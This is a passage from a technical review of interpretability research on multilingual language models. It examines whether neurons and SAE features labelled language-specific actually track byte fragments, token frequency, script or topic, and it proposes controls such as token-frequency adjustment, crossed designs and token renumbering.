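The lead of non-Latin scripts also depends on the cutoff. Among the lowest 5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, Maltese and Danish have more neurons than Hindi, and Korean has fewer than every other language except English. Danish shares some of these neurons with its neighbours. But Tibetan, Maltese and Afrikaans have the highest counts at this cutoff, and the model was probably trained on little text in all three. A language with little training text usually gets few tokens of its own and is also less familiar to the model, and the counts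 cannot separate these two effects.

### Assembling words and writing bytes

No published study seems to have directly tested whether neurons with a language label respond to byte fragments. Bricken and colleagues found Arabic features for single bytes, but these are SAE features rather than neurons, and they weren't selected with a language score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* includes a neuron in layer 31 that is automatically described as activating after certain Arabic tokens. This suggests that the neuron responds to particular tokens, but the description doesn't establish whether those tokens are fragments.

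Models put words together from tokens in a process called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how early layers turn the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word, and calls the result an inner lexicon.

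*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced the process in twelve models on English text. A few attention heads in layer 1 pass a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of the word. The feed-forward part of that layer then combines the signal with the last piece. In words of up to six tokens, the intermediate pieces relay information to the last one. Most of the process happens in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers, which would be roughly the first ten in Llama-3.1-8B.

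Gurgurov and colleagues found the language-specific neurons of that model mainly in layers 17 to 28. So most of these neurons probably don't assemble words from the input, unless words split into 16 tokens take far more layers to assemble than the English words in that study. This is evidence against one version of the fragment hypothesis.

Late neurons could still respond to fragments because the model has to write them. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter model to work with single bytes, so that it writes a Chinese character in three steps instead of one. The model sometimes got the first byte right and a later one wrong, which in one case turned a superscript into a currency symbol. Similarly, a model that has just written E0 must next write A4 or A5 for Devanagari, or a byte from BC to BF for Tibetan. A late-layer neuron that makes BD more likely would be active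 throughout Tibetan text and could be labeled "Tibetan" for that reason alone.

### The same languages with different tokenizers

Existing models differ in training data as well as tokenizers. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (*Alignment without Transfer*, 2026) trained 39 models with about one billion parameters each, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had about 64,000 tokens, but the tokenizers were trained on 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer trained on 419 languages has few tokens for each language.

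They first measured alignment, meaning how similarly a model represents a sentence and its translation. Their score is the share of sentence pairs in which each sentence is closer to its own translation than to any other sentence. Giving a language more vocabulary generally raised alignment in layers 0 to 8, while later layers had high alignment with every tokenizer. For English and German, at least 90 percent of pairs first matched in layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and in layer 10 with the two-language one. Comparisons of early layers across languages therefore partly measure the tokenizer's effect.

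Von Rad and colleagues also looked at neurons, though of another kind. Knowledge neurons are neurons on which the model's answer to a particular factual question depends. For each fact, such as which European country has the largest population, they found the top 100 neurons separately in each language. They set these neurons to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. The causal transfer rate from language s to language t is

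CTR = (d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

Here d_cross is the drop in language t after removing the neurons found in language s, and d_own is the drop after removing those found in t. Each b is the drop after removing neurons for a different fact, which corrects for neurons that support factual recall in general. The correction matters because removing neurons for a different fact lowered the log-probability by 3 to 7 nats, while removing random neurons lowered it by less than 0.02. A rate of 0 means the neurons found in one language have no fact-specific effect in the other, and a rate of 1 means they have as large an effect as that language's own neurons.

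With the 419-language tokenizer, the rate of sharing with English was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With the two-language tokenizers, it was 0.56 for French and 0.33 for Arabic, so Arabic shared about as much with English as French did with the 419-language tokenizer. The rate for Chinese changed little. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters already covers most Chinese text, so extra vocabulary mostly goes to combinations of characters.

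Some of the increase is due to better models, since a tokenizer with more entries for a language lets the model process more text per token. When von Rad and colleagues adjusted for model quality, between half and two thirds of the effect on sharing remained. The rate is also a ratio, so it can rise even when the absolute effect falls. This happened for German, where removing the language's own neurons did less damage under the better tokenizers.

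German and French, which share a script with English, still had higher causal transfer rates with it than Arabic and Chinese did. Adding English to the training data helped French, made little difference to German, and harmed Arabic and Chinese. This order was the same with all four tokenizers, so the tokenizer doesn't account for the whole difference. Script may not account for the rest, because German and French are also related to English and share many words with it. Von Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate script from language identity with only two pairs in each group.

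The experiment shows that changing only the tokenizer can substantially change the share of neurons two languages have in common, which is a reason for caution in treating this overlap as a sign of linguistic proximity. It doesn't show what language-associated neurons respond to, because it studied knowledge neurons, which matter for a fact, whereas LAPE looks for neurons that are much more active in some languages than in others. The tokenizers also covered nearly every character, so the experiment mainly varied the length of word pieces and barely tested the effect of byte fragments.

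### The same text with different token numbers

Languages also share neurons for reasons that have to do with common tokens. The English and Spanish word "actor" is one token with one number, so the model starts from the same vector in both languages. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, removed this link without changing the text. For a vocabulary of N tokens, they replaced each token number x in the second language with

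x′ = x + N

unless the token belonged to a set that they wanted the languages to share. The words, the way the tokenizer splits them and the frequency of each token stay the same, but "actor" in Spanish becomes a different token from "actor" in English.

One study trained 24 small models, each on English and one of six other languages. Each model was then trained further in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested on the same task in its second language. With the usual shared tokens, accuracy was 74.6 percent in Spanish and 61.3 percent in Arabic. With no shared tokens, it fell to 42.7 percent in Spanish and 32.9 percent in Arabic. Guessing would give 33 percent. English accuracy changed by about two points at most. Transfer to Arabic therefore depended on tokens shared with English, despite the different script. In Arabic and Chinese, the shared tokens with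 similar meanings in both languages are often English words.

In one of their settings, the two languages shared only the tokens whose meanings differ most between them. When English was paired with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili, the models represented these shared tokens more similarly across languages than tokens with matching meanings but different token IDs. A neuron that is active on both English and Turkish text could therefore be responding to a shared token rather than to anything else the languages have in common.

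Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, used the same renumbering with English as both languages. They trained a model on English, then continued training on English text with new token numbers, updating only the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). They tested whether the model made a verb agree with its subject when another noun came between them, as in "Dogs on the donkey play". In some runs, the first stage included sentences that demonstrate this rule. Those sentences raised accuracy after the second stage by 5.5 percentage points when the two stages shared all token numbers, 5.8 points when they shared 1,000 tokens, and 0.8 points when they shared none.

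Neither study measured individual neurons, but the second design would provide a baseline for research that does. One could train a model from scratch on two copies of English with separate token numbers and apply LAPE to both. The copies have the same grammar, letters and topics, so any neuron that LAPE finds for only one of them must depend on token identity. If LAPE found nearly as many of these neurons as it finds language-specific neurons in a comparable model trained on English and French, token identity might also explain why it labels most of the French neurons as French.

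### Separating fragments from language in existing models

Simpler controls require no new training. One can sort the tokens of a text into byte fragments and whole characters and calculate a neuron's activation probability for each type. If s is the share of fragments in a language, the overall activation probability is

p = s · p_fragment + (1 − s) · p_whole

Suppose a neuron is active on 90 percent of fragments and 5 percent of other tokens in both Odia and Hindi. If fragments make up 90 percent of the Odia tokens and 10 percent of the Hindi ones, the neuron is active on about 82 percent of all Odia tokens and about 14 percent of all Hindi tokens. This sixfold difference comes entirely from the tokenizer. A neuron that tracks Odia would be active on both types of token in Odia and on neither in Hindi.

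Saha and colleagues take a related precaution in their work on making Hindi the default language. Their list of tokens that count as Hindi excludes short pieces that several languages share and Devanagari tokens that decode to artifacts. They also repeat their main results with other reasonable lists. These steps make their measure of Hindi output more reliable, but they don't show whether the features they select respond to fragments.

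Averaging a neuron's activation over each word before comparing languages gives every word the same weight, however many tokens it has. Counting a word as active if any of its tokens is active would work less well, because a neuron active at random on 5 percent of tokens would then be active on 6 percent of English words and 58 percent of Odia words, which have more tokens. Chinese, Japanese and Thai have no spaces between words, so it is more practical to use a parallel corpus and count activations per sentence. Per-sentence counts have the opposite bias to per-token rates, since a neuron active on every token gets a higher count in the language with more tokens per sentence. Agreement between the per-token and per-sentence results would be more convincing than either alone.

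Researchers can also compare languages with similar fertility. In Llama 3, Chinese and Vietnamese have premiums of 1.30 and 1.40 but different scripts. With enough languages, regression can replace matching. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used regression to study a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to its role as an assistant. The higher a language's fertility, the less similar its direction was to the English one (correlation −0.875). After adjustment for each language's share of web text, fertility still explained part of this difference but no longer explained how strongly the direction was present. The same regression could be run on the neuron counts of Gurgurov and colleagues, but 21 languages are few for separating fertility from share of web text, because the two are so closely related.

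The most direct test changes the tokens while keeping the text and the model the same. Byte-level vocabularies usually contain the single bytes as well as many whole letters, so one can feed a model क as one token or as three single-byte tokens. A neuron that tracks Hindi or Devanagari should respond to both versions if the model recognizes the letter from its bytes. It may not, because *Fishing for Magikarp* found that single-byte tokens are often among those a model has rarely or never seen in training.

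Churchill and Skiena did the reverse, adding new tokens to Llama 3.2 1B for characters that its tokenizer splits. For each new token, they averaged the activations that the original fragments produce and searched for a single input vector that leads to a similar result. In tests on 12 languages, the model's last layer often represented sentences similarly before and after the change. Recording Tibetan neurons in both versions would test whether they depend on the fragments. If a neuron stopped activating in the new version, it was probably tracking the fragments. Continued activity would be harder to interpret, because the new vectors are designed to imitate the fragments they replace.

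## Token frequency and word order

Even when two languages share a script and the tokenizer splits both equally well, they differ in which tokens are common. For example, "de" is one of the most frequent tokens in French text but is rare in English. A unit that responds to "de" will therefore be active more often on French, and a score that only counts how often it is active will show a preference for French.

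### How one common word produces a preference

A unit's activation probability in language k is a sum over all tokens t:

p_k = Σ f_k(t) · r_k(t)

Here f_k(t) is the token's frequency, its share of all tokens in that language's text, and r_k(t) is the unit's firing rate, the share of the token's occurrences on which the unit is active. The frequencies depend on the text and the tokenizer, and only the firing rates depend on the unit.

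Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit is active on 90 percent of the occurrences of "de" and on 2 percent of all other tokens, whatever the language. If "de" makes up 4 percent of French tokens and 0.1 percent of English ones, the activation probabilities are

French: 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.02 ≈ 0.055

English: 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.02 ≈ 0.021

The unit is 2.6 times as active on French, although its firing rate on any given token is the same in both languages. If it were active often enough to pass SAE-LAPE's filter, the rule of one half would assign it to French alone.

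The unit's preference for French grows as it becomes more selective for "de". If it were active on 0.2 percent of other tokens instead of 2 percent, it would be 13 times as active on French. The limit is 40, the ratio between the two frequencies of "de". A clean detector of a single word can therefore look more language-specific than a noisy one.

The label would also depend on which other languages are compared. "De" is common in Spanish and Portuguese too, so the unit could look like one that French and Spanish share because they are related. The word is also common in Dutch, where it means "the".

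Some neurons reported as language-specific may respond only to a few common words or word forms. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* scores neurons in a multilingual antonym task by AUROC, the probability that a random example from the target language ranks above a random example from another language. Several neurons score a perfect 1 for Arabic. The automatic description of one mentions Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes, and the description of another mentions question words. If every Arabic prompt contains such a word, a neuron can separate the languages perfectly while responding to very little of Arabic.

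An activation rate also doesn't show which tokens a unit responds to most strongly. Andrylie and colleagues found a feature that SAE-LAPE assigned to Japanese even though it was strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. It was labeled Japanese because it was active, however weakly, on many more Japanese tokens than Bulgarian ones.

### Predicting activity from the tokens alone

The formula suggests a control. One can estimate a firing rate r̄(t) for each token from several languages together, and use it to predict how active the unit should be in each language if only the token mattered:

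p̂_k = Σ f_k(t) · r̄(t)

The difference between the actual and the predicted value is

p_k − p̂_k = Σ f_k(t) · [r_k(t) − r̄(t)]

Demographers make the same adjustment when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures. For the "de" unit, the difference is zero in both languages, so the adjustment removes its preference for French entirely.

Most units would probably fall in between. Suppose another unit is active on 90 percent of the occurrences of "de" in both languages, but on 10 percent of other tokens in French and only 2 percent in English. Its activation probability is 0.132 in French and 0.021 in English. If it fired at its English rates on French text, its activation probability there would be 0.055. Token frequency therefore accounts for 0.034 of the 0.111 difference, or about a third, and the rest comes from different firing rates on the same tokens.

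This example predicts the French value from the English firing rates because pooling the two languages would be misleading. In two corpora of equal size, 98 percent of the occurrences of "de" are French, so the pooled rate for "de" would be almost identical to the French one. If the unit responded to "de" only in French, the control would hardly show it. Taking the firing rates only from the other languages is safer.

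A more serious problem is that many tokens occur in only one language. English text contains almost no Devanagari, so it provides no firing rates for most Hindi tokens. Pooling the two languages just gives these tokens their Hindi rates, so the prediction for Hindi will be nearly perfect whether the unit tracks Hindi, Devanagari or a handful of words. The control works best for pairs with many tokens in common, such as French and Spanish or Hindi and Marathi. For Hindi and English, it can test only the small part of the text made up of shared tokens.

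### The same token in two languages

For tokens that French shares with another language, matching their frequencies is simpler than predicting the effect of frequency differences. A researcher can sample each token equally often from both languages, for example 500 commas and 200 instances of "2024" from each, and compare the unit's activity on the two samples. A unit that depends only on the current token should be equally active on both, while one that tracks French should be more active on the French sample.

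The choice of tokens matters when comparing a unit's firing rates across languages. "De" occurs in English mainly in names such as "Rio de Janeiro", so a lower firing rate on "de" in English might be due to the names. Numerals and punctuation are safer, especially in a parallel corpus, where they occur in sentences with the same meaning. Even then, a unit that fires more on Hindi commas might be responding to the Devanagari text before them rather than to Hindi. Comparing Hindi commas with Marathi ones would remove this difference, since Marathi is also written in Devanagari.

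Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published experiment in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They then measured how strongly the noun activated its own language's features, with and without the rest of the sentence before it. In Gemma 2 2B, a French or Korean noun activated those features less when it followed Spanish text than when it appeared by itself. The noun is the same in both cases, so these features can't depend only on the current token.

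French is the more informative case because it shares a script with Spanish, so a change of script can't explain the drop. But the experiment also changes the noun's position, since the noun comes first without the Spanish text. A stricter comparison would put the same French noun after a French beginning and after a Spanish one of equal length. Five sentences per language is also a very small sample.

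Two studies of unwanted language switching provide further evidence against the simplest token account. Models sometimes switch to Chinese in the middle of an answer in another language. *SASFT* (2025) found that the pre-activation of a Chinese feature (its value before the autoencoder's activation function) rises over the tokens leading up to the switch. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found the same pattern in all five models it examined. The tokens before the switch are not Chinese, so the feature can't be responding only to Chinese tokens in the text so far.

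A feature that rises before the first Chinese token appears might still be responding to the tokens the model is about to write. A model that is likely to continue in Chinese must already give Chinese tokens a higher probability, and the feature could reflect this. This would be most plausible in late layers. Andrylie and colleagues compared the directions of their features with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens, and found that features in deeper layers increasingly favour tokens of their own language.

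A thorough control would therefore sort activations by the next token as well as the current one. The formula stays the same, except that t now stands for the next token. A unit that is active before "de" in any language would seem to depend on context after the first adjustment, but would show no remaining preference for French after the second.

### What a minimum level of activity selects for

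The "de" unit is active on only 5.5 percent of French tokens, too few to pass the filter in either LAPE or SAE-LAPE. The number of words a unit must respond to in order to pass depends on how frequent those words are.

Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most frequent token is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. In a text with 50,000 different tokens, the two most frequent would then make up 13 percent of the text, enough to meet SAE-LAPE's threshold. Meeting LAPE's threshold for LLaMA-2 70B would take about the 200 most frequent tokens.

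SAE-LAPE also requires a feature to be active in 98 percent of a language's examples. Because the examples average about 40 tokens, this requirement adds almost nothing for a feature whose activity is spread evenly over the text. It mainly excludes features whose activity is concentrated in some of the examples, as one would expect for a feature that tracks a particular subject.

Features that respond to function words pass the filter easily, since nearly every sentence contains some. So do features that respond to a script, which for a language like Thai can be active on most tokens of every sentence. A feature for the French subjunctive would fail, even if it never responded to any other language, because most French sentences have no subjunctive. The filter therefore removes many of the features that people would most readily call linguistic. A feature that tracks French as such would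 pass as easily as one that tracks common French words, so passing the filter is not evidence that a feature tracks one rather than the other.

Andrylie and colleagues examined where the features that SAE-LAPE assigned to English were active in one English sentence. In layers 0 to 2, they were active on words such as "has", "the", "of" and "and", and on the commas. In layer 15, they were active on almost the whole sentence. The early features seem to detect common words, though their activity on commas suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. SAE-LAPE would not have assigned a feature to English if the feature responded only to commas, because most of the other languages use them too.

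The 10 percent cutoff can also let through features that track spelling. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. In the final layer of the model it studied, about 20 percent of these features raised or lowered the probability of a large set of next tokens that nearly all began with the same letter. Many common French words begin with "d", such as "de", "du", "des" and "dans", while many common English words begin with "t", such as "the", "to" and "that". A feature for tokens beginning with "d" could therefore be much more active on French than on English. It is unknown whether SAE-LAPE has selected any such features.

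### Shuffling the words

If units tracked a language through its grammar, shuffling the words should affect those units. Verma and colleagues randomly reordered the words within each text and ran LAPE and SAE-LAPE again with all other settings unchanged. They used FLORES+ and two other multilingual datasets, taking about 1,000 examples per language from each dataset that covered it. Shuffling doesn't change the script or the frequency of each word. It changes the tokens only slightly, for example when a word moves to the beginning of a sentence and loses the space before it.

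In Llama-3.2-1B, the lists of units selected using original and shuffled text often had a Jaccard similarity above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages in Cyrillic script. Two lists of equal length with that similarity share at least 82 percent of their units. The lists of neurons had moderate to high overlap in all languages, but the SAE features of several languages in Latin script were less stable. In Gemma-2-2B, the SAE features also had high overlap, although few features were selected for some languages.

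Some of the high values may simply reflect how the text was divided. Verma and colleagues don't say how they divided Chinese, Japanese and Thai text, which has no spaces between words. If they split only at spaces, many of these sentences would have kept most of their original order. But Korean, Russian and Bulgarian do use spaces, so this can't explain the whole pattern.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the units rely more on tokens and spelling than on syntax. Their result is evidence against the idea that most of the units track syntax, but it doesn't favour token detectors over units that track the language itself, because both should stay active when a sentence is shuffled. Shuffled French contains "de" as often as before and is still recognizably French. Units that track script or topic should stay active too, since a shuffled Hindi sentence about cricket is still in Devanagari and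 still about cricket. Shuffling also leaves the differences in token frequency between languages unchanged, so it doesn't control for frequency.

The less stable Latin-script features are harder to interpret. Verma and colleagues suggest that these features depend on local patterns that shuffling destroys. This is plausible because languages in Latin script share many tokens. A single Thai token is enough to identify Thai, but "de" could be French, Spanish or Dutch, and the words around it help show which. If so, the unstable features would be better candidates than the stable ones for tracking a language from context.

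But these features may be close to a cutoff. At the ratio of 0.8 that Verma and colleagues use, a feature with activation probabilities of 0.20 for Spanish and 0.155 for French counts as specific to Spanish, and a rise to 0.165 for French would make it shared. With several related languages in the comparison, many features could be near this cutoff. Verma and colleagues report that the distributions of entropy and activation probability hardly changed after shuffling. But both lists had to pass the same filters, so they would look similar even if individual features had changed. Measuring how much the activity of each feature on the original list changed would be more informative.

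Mixing two languages, instead of scrambling one, could distinguish token detectors from units that use context. Suppose a text randomly alternates words from a Spanish sentence and its French translation. A French unit that depends only on the current token would be as active on each French word as in ordinary French text. A unit that uses context would be less active on the French words and perhaps somewhat active on the Spanish ones. This test would extend Deng and colleagues' experiment from single nouns to whole texts.

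A unit that responded to thousands of French words wherever they occurred would count as a token detector in this test, but it would also be reasonable to say that it tracks the French vocabulary. The right label depends on how much of the vocabulary the unit covers and whether it also responds to words that only other languages use.

### Neurons that promote common or rare tokens

A token's frequency in the training data can also affect a unit directly. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower the score of each possible next token roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They studied these neurons mainly in Pythia 410M, a small model whose public training corpus let them count how often each token occurs.

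A model that has little idea what comes next can do reasonably well by guessing common tokens. In Pythia, the less certain the model's prediction was, the closer it came to the overall frequency distribution of tokens. To find neurons that contribute to this, Stolfo and colleagues defined a list of numbers v, with one entry for each token i in the vocabulary:

v_i = ln p_i − mean(ln p)

Here p_i is the token's frequency in the training corpus. They then replaced the activation of one neuron in the last layer with its average value, which changed the model's token scores from l to l′. Finally, they restored the part of the scores that lies along v:

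l″ = l′ + [(l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²] v

If replacing the neuron's activation changes the model's prediction error much more with the scores l′ than with l″, most of the neuron's effect must have come from favouring common or rare tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in Pythia 410M, GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

One of them, neuron 417 in layer 23, brings the model's predictions closer to the token frequency distribution by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

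In a multilingual model trained mainly on English, the most common tokens are mostly English. A neuron that raises rare tokens relative to common ones would therefore raise Hindi tokens relative to English ones without responding to Hindi in particular. If the neuron is more active when the model is uncertain, and the model is less certain about Hindi, it might also be more active on Hindi text. A method that selects neurons by comparing English and Hindi could then label it a "Hindi" neuron. Comparing several languages that the model has seen little of would help expose the mistake, since the neuron should be active for all of them.

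In a Persian language model, neurons labeled as specific to Japanese may be responding to rare tokens. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to the model, ParsBERT. In nearly every layer, most of the language-specific neurons were for Japanese, while English, French, German and Turkish had few or none. The paper interprets this as ParsBERT devoting many specialized neurons to Japanese tokens. But a Persian model has little reason to learn Japanese, so the neurons may instead respond to tokens it has hardly ever seen, or to a placeholder that its tokenizer uses for unknown characters. Checking which tokens activate the neurons would test this.

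One could test for a general effect of rarity by comparing Hindi and English tokens that are equally frequent in the training data. A unit that responds to any rare token should be equally active on both. The match would be imperfect because the Hindi word for "is" might be as frequent as an English noun like "harvest", and these differ in grammatical role as well as language. Comparing function words of equal frequency in the two languages would be better, but there may be few such pairs.

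The correction that Stolfo and colleagues use could also be adapted to neurons with a language label. Using overall token frequencies would remove too much, since a neuron that raises all Hindi tokens at the expense of English ones also changes the balance between rare and common tokens. Instead, one could define v for Hindi tokens alone, subtract their mean, and set all other entries to zero, so that the correction restores only the balance between common and rare Hindi tokens. If most of the neuron's effect on Hindi text then disappeared, the neuron would mainly be adjusting word frequencies within Hindi. Any remaining effect could still come from raising Devanagari tokens in general.

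No published study seems to have controlled for token frequency in language-associated units, whether by matching samples, predicting activity from tokens or correcting the output scores. No one seems to have searched for token frequency neurons in a multilingual model either. If the aim is only to compare how common tokens are in each language's text, matching samples and predicting activity from tokens need only the activations that LAPE already computes, recorded separately for each token. Controlling for how rare tokens were in training also requires a model with a public training corpus, or at least a good estimate of how often each token occurred in that corpus.

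## The subject matter of the text used to find the neurons

The common words in a text depend on its subject as well as its language. Hindi articles about Indian districts are full of the word जिला ("district"), and English articles about software are full of "file" and "user". A researcher who looks for Hindi neurons by comparing these two collections may find a neuron that responds to administrative geography in any language.

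### How corpora differ from language to language

Wikipedia's language editions differ in how they are written as well as in topic. Volunteers write each edition separately, and some editions rely heavily on bots. The Vietnamese edition, for example, has a great many short articles on plant and animal species that bots generated from templates. Vietnamese is one of the seven languages Tang and colleagues used, and a neuron that responds to Latin species names, or to the stock phrases around them, could be more active on their Vietnamese text than on their French text.

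Genre also varies between corpora, since the only large text available for a small language may be a Bible translation. Text cleaning leaves different amounts of markup in each corpus, such as table cells and map coordinates. Web text in small languages often contains website menus, machine translations and stray sentences in other languages. If only one language's corpus contains such material, a neuron that responds to it can be labelled as specific to that language.

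Before the 2024 work on language-specific neurons, researchers had already seen a neuron's apparent meaning change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four English datasets through BERT, an early language model from Google. For each neuron they examined, they read the ten sentences from a given dataset that activated it most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with the date of an event, and those from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone using only the Quora dataset might have concluded that the neuron responded to song titles.

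Other neurons behaved similarly. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the lists of neurons' top sentences, compared with 14 percent of the lists of random sentences. But a neuron's pattern usually changed with the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

This result doesn't transfer directly to LAPE. The "neurons" were elements of BERT's output vector for a sentence, not feed-forward neurons, and the method looked only at extreme values, while LAPE counts activity on every token. In a more relevant measurement, which used whole datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-word pairs they tested showed such a trend, but only 1.9 percent did in all four datasets. They recommend testing any interpretation on several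 datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes a simpler precaution by counting how many of the datasets that make up the Pile, a training corpus, supply the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly. Each set of prompts came from at least two datasets, though according to the paper the illusion could still occur. The same count for a Hindi neuron would show whether its strongest activity is confined to encyclopedia articles.

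### How large a difference in topic would have to be

For neurons that LAPE selects, topic is a weaker rival explanation than script. Devanagari makes up nearly all of a Hindi corpus and almost none of a French one, whereas most topics occur in both and differ only in their share of the text. Suppose a neuron is active on 90 percent of the tokens in articles about places and on 2 percent of other tokens. Suppose also that places take up 60 percent of one language's corpus and 15 percent of the corpora of six other languages, which is a very large difference. The activation probabilities are

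0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.02 ≈ 0.55 in the first language

0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.02 ≈ 0.15 in each of the others

The neuron passes LAPE's threshold of about one half. But its entropy is 1.78 nats, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages, so LAPE would very probably discard it as a general neuron.

A neuron that detects a topic could still be labeled language-specific if one language's corpus were almost all one genre and the other corpora lacked that genre. Topic can determine whether a neuron near a cutoff gets the label. A neuron can also respond to a combination of topic and language, such as one that responds only to Indonesian place names.

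### The same sentences in every language

The main studies differ in how far their selection texts control for topic:

| Study | Text used to select neurons or features | Same content in every language? |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Wikipedia, 100 million tokens per language | No |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* | Wikipedia, 100,000 tokens per language | No |
| *Isolating Culture Neurons* | Wikipedia, 100 million tokens per language, and cultural texts, 10 million tokens per culture | No |
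| Kojima and colleagues | FLORES-200 and PAWS-X, 500 texts per language | Roughly |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Several collections of translated sentences | Partly, since the collections vary by language |
| Verma and colleagues | FLORES+, 997 sentences per language | Yes |

A parallel corpus such as FLORES+ keeps topic the same in every language, but parallel corpora are small. A set of 997 FLORES+ sentences amounts to tens of thousands of tokens, so activation probabilities are estimated less precisely and the text covers few subjects and styles. A neuron that is active mainly in Hindi dialogue, for instance, might be missed.

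The other drawback is that only the English text is original. The FLORES sentences come from English-language sites such as Wikinews and Wikivoyage and were translated into the other languages. Translators tend to follow the sentence structure of the original, and a neuron that responds to traces of translation would be active for every language except English. Many of the neurons that the distribution-aware method labels "English" also have this profile. Translation can't explain those neurons, because the method found them on Wikipedia, but it could explain similar neurons found on FLORES+.

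### Crossing language with subject

A crossed design avoids translation by sampling each language in several domains, meaning subjects or genres. Suppose the original search compared Hindi articles about places with English articles about software. Three neurons are each active on 60 percent of the Hindi tokens and 1 percent of the English ones, so a selection score based on activation probability cannot tell them apart. Adding the two missing combinations does:

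| | Hindi, places | Hindi, software | English, places | English, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 60% | 58% | 2% | 1% |
| Neuron B | 60% | 6% | 55% | 1% |
| Neuron C | 60% | 5% | 4% | 1% |

The effect of language is the average of the two Hindi values minus the average of the two English values. The effect of subject is calculated the same way, using places and software. For neuron A, the effect of language is 57.5 percentage points and the effect of subject is 1.5, so its preference follows the language. For neuron B, the effects are 5 and 54, so the label "Hindi" would be wrong.

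Neuron C has effects of 30 and 29 points, which suggests that it responds to each property about equally. In fact it is hardly active unless both are present. The interaction measures this:

(60 − 5) − (4 − 1) = 52 points

The difference between places and software is 52 points larger in Hindi than in English. A neuron identified as Hindi-specific from this text might respond to जिला ("district") or to the names of Indian districts in Devanagari.

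A crossed design can use large amounts of original text, but it matches content less closely than a parallel corpus does. Hindi articles about places, for example, are mostly about India, unlike most English ones. Script and tokens also change with the language, so neuron A could be tracking the Devanagari script.

### Neurons for culture

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* tries to separate language from cultural content. It covers six cultures, each paired with a language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. It first applies LAPE to Wikipedia to find language-specific neurons. It then applies the same formula and 1 percent cutoff to MUREL, a collection of 69 datasets with 85.2 million tokens of culturally specific text, and calls this method Culture Activation Probability Entropy (CAPE). MUREL includes proverbs, idioms, fairy tales, slang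 and answers to the World Values Survey rewritten as statements, such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("Family is important in my life").

The last step removes the language's neurons from those of the matching culture:

pure culture neurons = culture neurons − language neurons

Averaged over cultures and four models, 43.3 percent of a culture's neurons are also on the list for its language, and the other 56.7 percent count as pure culture neurons. Each culture is compared only with its own language, so a neuron that LAPE assigned to Russian and CAPE assigned to Persian would count as a pure Persian culture neuron.

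The paper tests the neurons by setting them to zero and measuring the change in perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse. The test text is a held-out part of MUREL with 100,000 tokens per culture. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the pure culture neurons has about 76.3 percent of the effect of zeroing all the culture neurons. Perplexity rises mainly on text from the matching culture, and zeroing random neurons has almost no effect. The paper concludes that a large share of cultural knowledge lies in neurons that are largely independent of language processing.

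The experiment doesn't establish this, because culture and language never vary separately. It includes no Danish texts about Persian customs or Persian texts about Danish customs. A neuron that responds to Persian letters would be as selective in MUREL as in Wikipedia, so CAPE would label it "Persian culture". If it narrowly missed the cutoff on Wikipedia, it would count as a pure culture neuron.

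The genres in MUREL also differ between languages. Its sources include German dialect data and fairy tales, classical Chinese poems and Danish idioms. A neuron that responds to German dialect spellings could therefore be mistaken for one that responds to German culture. Zeroing it would harm predictions on the held-out German text, which comes from the same sources, so the ablation cannot show which explanation is correct.

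*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar criticism. It finds a large overlap between the neurons selected on Wikipedia and those selected on MUREL, and speculates that most of the latter are really language neurons. It points out that such neurons should have little effect when the model answers questions about a culture in English. These questions provide one of the missing combinations because they keep the cultural content but change the language.

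### Neurons from Wikipedia on other text

Researchers can also select neurons on one corpus and test them on another. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selected neurons on Wikipedia and tested them on FLORES+ and on unseen Wikipedia text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the damage from replacing the neurons' activations was at least as concentrated on the labelled language in FLORES+ as in the Wikipedia text. The paper's selectivity ratio was higher on FLORES+ (641) than on Wikipedia (274).

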